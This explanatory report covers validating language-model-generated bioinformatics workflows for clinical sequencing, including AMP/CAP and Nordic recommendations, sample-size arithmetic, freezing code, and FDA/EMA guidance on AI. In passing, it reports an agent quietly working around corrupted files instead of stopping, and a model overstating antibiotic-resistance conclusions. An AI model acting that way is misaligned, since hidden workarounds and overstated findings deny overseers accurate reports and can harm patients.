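Roy, Coldren and colleagues (2018), in *Standards and Guidelines for Validating Next-Generation Sequencing Bioinformatics Pipelines*, set out 17 recommendations for the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the College of American Pathologists (CAP). They cover workflows that start from sequencing reads and produce a list of small variants. These are changes to single DNA letters, and insertions and deletions (indels) of up to 21 letters. Several of the recommendations have direct consequences for generated code:

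| Recommendation | Consequence for a generated workflow |
|---|---|
| Each laboratory validates the workflow itself | A model's benchmark score is not enough |
| A qualified medical professional oversees the validation | Another model can help with the review but can't approve the workflow |
| The validation uses the same software and hardware as patient care | A successful test on a laptop doesn't carry over to the hospital's server |
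| The laboratory reports accuracy separately for each type of variant | One overall score is not enough |
| Simulated data can supplement human samples but not replace them | Test data written by the model are not enough |
| The laboratory validates again after any significant change | A rewritten workflow needs new evidence |

The medical professional needs training and certification in interpreting sequencing data and has the authority to reject the workflow. They can ask a specialist to review the algorithms but remain responsible for the whole analysis. Roy and colleagues also expect them to understand every change fully, which is hard when an agent rewrites hundreds of lines at a time.

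Other recommendations deal with silent errors. For example, a program may cut the last 30 letters from each read to remove artificial sequence added in the laboratory. If it runs at the wrong point in the workflow, it cuts 30 letters of the patient's DNA instead. File transfers can also fail silently. The usual formats for reads and variants have no marker for the end of the file, so a workflow can analyse part of a file as though it were complete. Roy and colleagues require a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, to detect incomplete files. A laboratory can test a generated workflow's checksum verification by shortening a file and seeing whether the workflow stops.

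*Recommendations for bioinformatics in clinical practice* (Lavrichenko, Engdal and colleagues, 2025) presents 16 recommendations from 13 clinical units, nearly all in the Nordic countries. It recommends human review of all code used for patients, version control with Git, and the use of containers. It also recommends testing the components separately, then together, and then testing the whole workflow.

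Both sets of recommendations rest mainly on professional experience. Roy and colleagues searched about 15,000 articles and found only 14 suitable validation studies, which used from 5 to 297 samples. The Nordic units gave every member a veto and recommended only practices already in use at two or more sites. Neither group measured whether laboratories that follow its recommendations make fewer errors.

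### Sensitivity and precision for each type of variant

Clinical laboratories measure a workflow's precision and its recall, which they call sensitivity (the share of real variants that it finds). In this made-up example, a laboratory tests a workflow on samples with 360 known variants:

| Type of variant | Known | Found | False reports | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-letter changes | 300 | 298 | 3 | 99.3% | 99.0% |
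| Indels | 60 | 48 | 6 | 80.0% | 88.9% |
| Both | 360 | 346 | 9 | 96.1% | 97.5% |

The workflow misses one indel in five, even though its overall figures look good. A generated workflow could easily have this weakness if its filters worked well only for single-letter changes.

To measure sensitivity, the laboratory needs samples that it has already examined by another method. Suppose a sample has 100 variants and the workflow reports 90 of them, with no false reports. If the laboratory rechecks only those 90, it will confirm them all and miss the other 10. Roy and colleagues prefer a reference method that uses a different technology, because a similar one may miss the same variants.

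Many laboratories use public reference samples, such as those from the Genome in a Bottle Consortium. Lavrichenko and colleagues warn against relying on these samples too heavily, because developers also use them to train the tools. They recommend adding real cases that a validated method has already solved. These cases are also biased, since they show whether a new workflow finds previously found variants but are less useful for measuring false positives. The Nordic units also inserted artificial variants into real data, and found that these may not trigger filters that depend on the surrounding sequence.

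### How many known cases are enough

If a workflow detects each variant independently with probability *P*, the chance that it detects all of *n* variants is *P*ⁿ. For a workflow with a 95% detection rate, the chance of detecting all of 59 variants is 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048, or just under 5%, and the chance is smaller for a workflow with a lower rate. A laboratory whose workflow detects all 59 can therefore be 95% confident that its detection rate is at least 95%. Testing 58 variants is not quite enough, because the chance is then 0.051, which is above 5%.

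Roy and colleagues give the general formula

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*P*),

where *C* is the confidence level and *P* is the success rate that the laboratory wants to demonstrate. At 95% confidence, rounding up gives:

| Success rate to demonstrate | Cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If there are no errors in *n* cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, so 300 clean cases give a limit of 1%. Likewise, a perfect score on a language model test with 20 independent studies, the number in BixBench3, would support only a success rate of at least 86%.

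A success rate of 95% may be too low for a medical test. If 1,000 patients each have one important variant, a workflow that is right 95% of the time will miss 50 of those variants, and one that is right 99% of the time will miss 10.

Roy and colleagues apply the formula to each category separately. A laboratory that wants to show 95% reliability for both single-letter changes and indels needs at least 59 of each, and another 59 if it also reports more complex variants. If it gets one of the 59 in a category wrong, the result supports a success rate of only about 92%. A laboratory that allows for one miss needs 93 cases to support 95%.

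If the workflow gets a case wrong and the sample was sound, Roy and colleagues require the laboratory either to change the workflow and validate it again or to state the limitation in patients' reports, rather than simply replace the case.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future patients. If all 59 variants come from samples prepared with the same kit, they provide almost no evidence about how the workflow will perform on samples prepared with another kit. The samples should include difficult cases, such as tumours in which only a few cells carry the variant.

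### Why generated code has to be frozen

Validation results apply only to the workflow that the laboratory tested. If a model writes a new workflow for each run, such as for each patient, the new workflow may differ from the tested one, so the earlier results no longer show how reliable it is.

Suppose 2% of the workflows a model writes contain a serious error. If a laboratory has the model write a new workflow for each of 59 test cases, there is about a 30% chance that none of the 59 will contain a serious error (0.98⁵⁹ = 0.304). If the laboratory then has the model write a new workflow for each of 250 batches of patients, it should expect about five faulty workflows, each of which could affect a whole batch.

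A laboratory could try to validate the model as a generator of workflows. If 299 independently generated workflows all passed a thorough test, this would support a success rate of at least 99%. But the laboratory still wouldn't know which future workflow was faulty, and it would have to start again whenever the provider changed the model. It is much simpler to generate a workflow once, freeze it and test that version thoroughly. The process has five steps:

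1. Developers use the model to write and revise the workflow on test data until they are satisfied with it.
2. A person reviews the code and saves it in Git, where each saved version has a unique identifier. The laboratory also fixes the settings, software versions, reference genome and databases.
3. The laboratory validates this exact version on the system it will use for patients.
4. It analyses patients' samples with this version only, and the model can't edit it.
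5. Any later change creates a new version, and the qualified professional decides how much of the validation to repeat.

According to Roy and colleagues, changing even one line of code without appropriate revalidation is unacceptable for patient care. This rules out agents that repair the workflow while analysing patients' samples, even if the repair is correct. A clinical workflow should stop and alert someone when it finds a corrupted file, not work around the problem as Fa and colleagues' agent sometimes did.

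For minor workflow releases, Lavrichenko and colleagues suggest testing the components and their connections, then checking that everything that worked before still works. Major releases also need tests of the wider system, its speed and its ease of use. Even a small edit can require a lot of work. Laboratories keep databases of the large structural variants that their workflows often report, including many false ones, and must rebuild these databases after any update that significantly affects those reports.

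The two groups differ slightly on what to do when a new version misses a variant that an older one found. The Nordic units may accept this if the new version is better overall, whereas Roy and colleagues would require the laboratory to fix or disclose the problem, so disclosing it would satisfy both.

Freezing the code doesn't guarantee identical output. Lavrichenko and colleagues note that most workflows on a computing cluster give slightly different results from run to run. The laboratory should therefore decide how much variation is acceptable before it starts testing.

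Laboratories also have a practical reason to freeze the code. Nearly all the Nordic units keep their computing systems disconnected from the internet to protect patients' data, so an agent that depends on a company's online model couldn't work there. A laboratory could run an open-weight model locally, but if the model took part in the analysis, the laboratory would have to validate the model too.

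### The Purolea warning letter

In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned Purolea, a homeopathic drug manufacturer that had relied on AI to meet legal requirements. The labels of two of its products promised relief from shingles and genital herpes. The warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), concerns manufacturing documents, not data analysis.

The company's owner told FDA investigators that she had used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA objected that she had not reviewed these documents to make sure they were accurate and met its manufacturing rules.

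The investigators also found that Purolea had sold its products without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces drugs of the required quality. The owner replied that she didn't know the law required this because the AI agent had never told her. FDA told her that if she resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from the company's quality unit must review and approve the output.

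DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes this as the first time FDA has cited a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet these rules. But AI was only one of the company's problems. Investigators found insects and filth in the facility, and the company had not tested its finished products for microbes or adequately tested their ingredients.

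The letter doesn't include the owner's prompts, so it is unclear whether she had asked the agent what the law required. Either way, checking the generated documents for mistakes might not have revealed the missing validation, because the reviewer also had to know that the law required it. The same risk applies to data analysis.

### Guidance on evidence produced with AI

FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* is closer to data analysis. It covers AI that produces information or data to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and recommends judging whether a model is credible for a particular "context of use". Companies would do this in seven steps, based on the risk the model poses, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA issues detailed guidance for biopharma industry*. The draft, published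 in January 2025, is non-binding and marked "Not for implementation".

It isn't obvious how this would apply to a workflow that a language model wrote and a laboratory then froze, because an ordinary program produces the data and the model isn't involved when it runs. A company that plans to submit such results would be wise to ask FDA early, and to keep the validation records in any case.

In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles for AI in drug development. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) covers AI that generates or analyses evidence at any stage, from laboratory studies to monitoring after a drug goes on sale. The principles include a risk-based approach and a clear context of use, but they don't set a sample size or an acceptable error rate. FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug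 Development* describes them as principles developers "can consider", so they are much less demanding than the clinical sequencing recommendations.

RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that FDA's drug centre has added AI to its planned guidance topics. However, Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. Searches for new guidance may also need to include "super intelligence", the term FDA (2026) now uses in place of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.

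### Matching the checks to the use

Full validation takes a lot of time and labor. Lavrichenko and colleagues report that a whole-genome workflow can use days or weeks of processor time, and that checking results by hand is a substantial burden for specialists as well as programmers. To save time, several units test new code on a few chromosomes first. One unit combined variants from several patients into a single "super-sick" genome to test many of them in one run. Even accredited laboratories don't seek accreditation for every analysis, because some are too rare or change too often to justify the cost.

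Exploratory research rarely needs this much testing. Suppose a workflow suggests 20 genes for a laboratory to study, and two are wrong. If the researchers test all 20 by another method before drawing conclusions, the mistakes waste two experiments. Finding 59 suitable known cases beforehand could easily take more work. The follow-up experiments won't recover genes the workflow missed, but that may be acceptable in exploratory work.

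*Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that sets checks according to each task's risk. It rates explaining a concept to students as low risk, writing code as moderate, interpreting antibiotic resistance as high, and drawing conclusions for patient care or public health as very high. For code, it recommends running tests, using version control, recording software dependencies and reviewing the workflow. It considers language models unsuitable for making clinical or public health decisions independently.

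The framework also rates the model's output as "unsupported" if the code fails to run and "unsafe" if it runs but gives misleading results. Ranking the second failure as worse is sensible because the error is silent.

Ang and colleagues give the example of a report on a bacterium with the gene *blaCTX-M*, which is associated with resistance to some antibiotics. The model's output describes the bacterium as an outbreak threat that resists all beta-lactam antibiotics, a large group that includes penicillin. Even if the workflow identified the gene correctly, the gene alone doesn't establish either conclusion. A specialist would need to confirm the exact form of the gene, compare the finding with laboratory tests of resistance where available, and look for evidence that the infection is spreading. Roy and colleagues' recommendations end with the list of variants and don't cover these checks,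 so a validated workflow can still lead to an unsafe conclusion.

Ang and colleagues have not tested the framework, and it sets no numerical thresholds. Its rating for code is also too general, since a script that draws a practice chart and one that selects a cancer treatment carry very different risks. It makes more sense to base the checks on how people will use the result:

| Use of the result | Reasonable checks |
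|---|---|
| Choosing what to study next | Save the code and settings, test them on a small dataset with a known answer, and confirm important findings by another method |
| Supporting a published conclusion | Add an expert review, a comparison with independent evidence, and a test of whether other reasonable choices change the conclusion |
| Guiding a patient's treatment | Freeze the workflow, validate it for each type of variant and sample, and obtain a qualified professional's approval |

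A workflow can move from one of these categories to another. Many standard sequencing file formats, for example, came from research and then entered clinical use. Roy and colleagues point out that the formats don't require information that identifies the patient, so a laboratory that adopts them unchanged could assign results to the wrong person. A research workflow also needs new validation before a hospital uses it, even if it has worked well for years.
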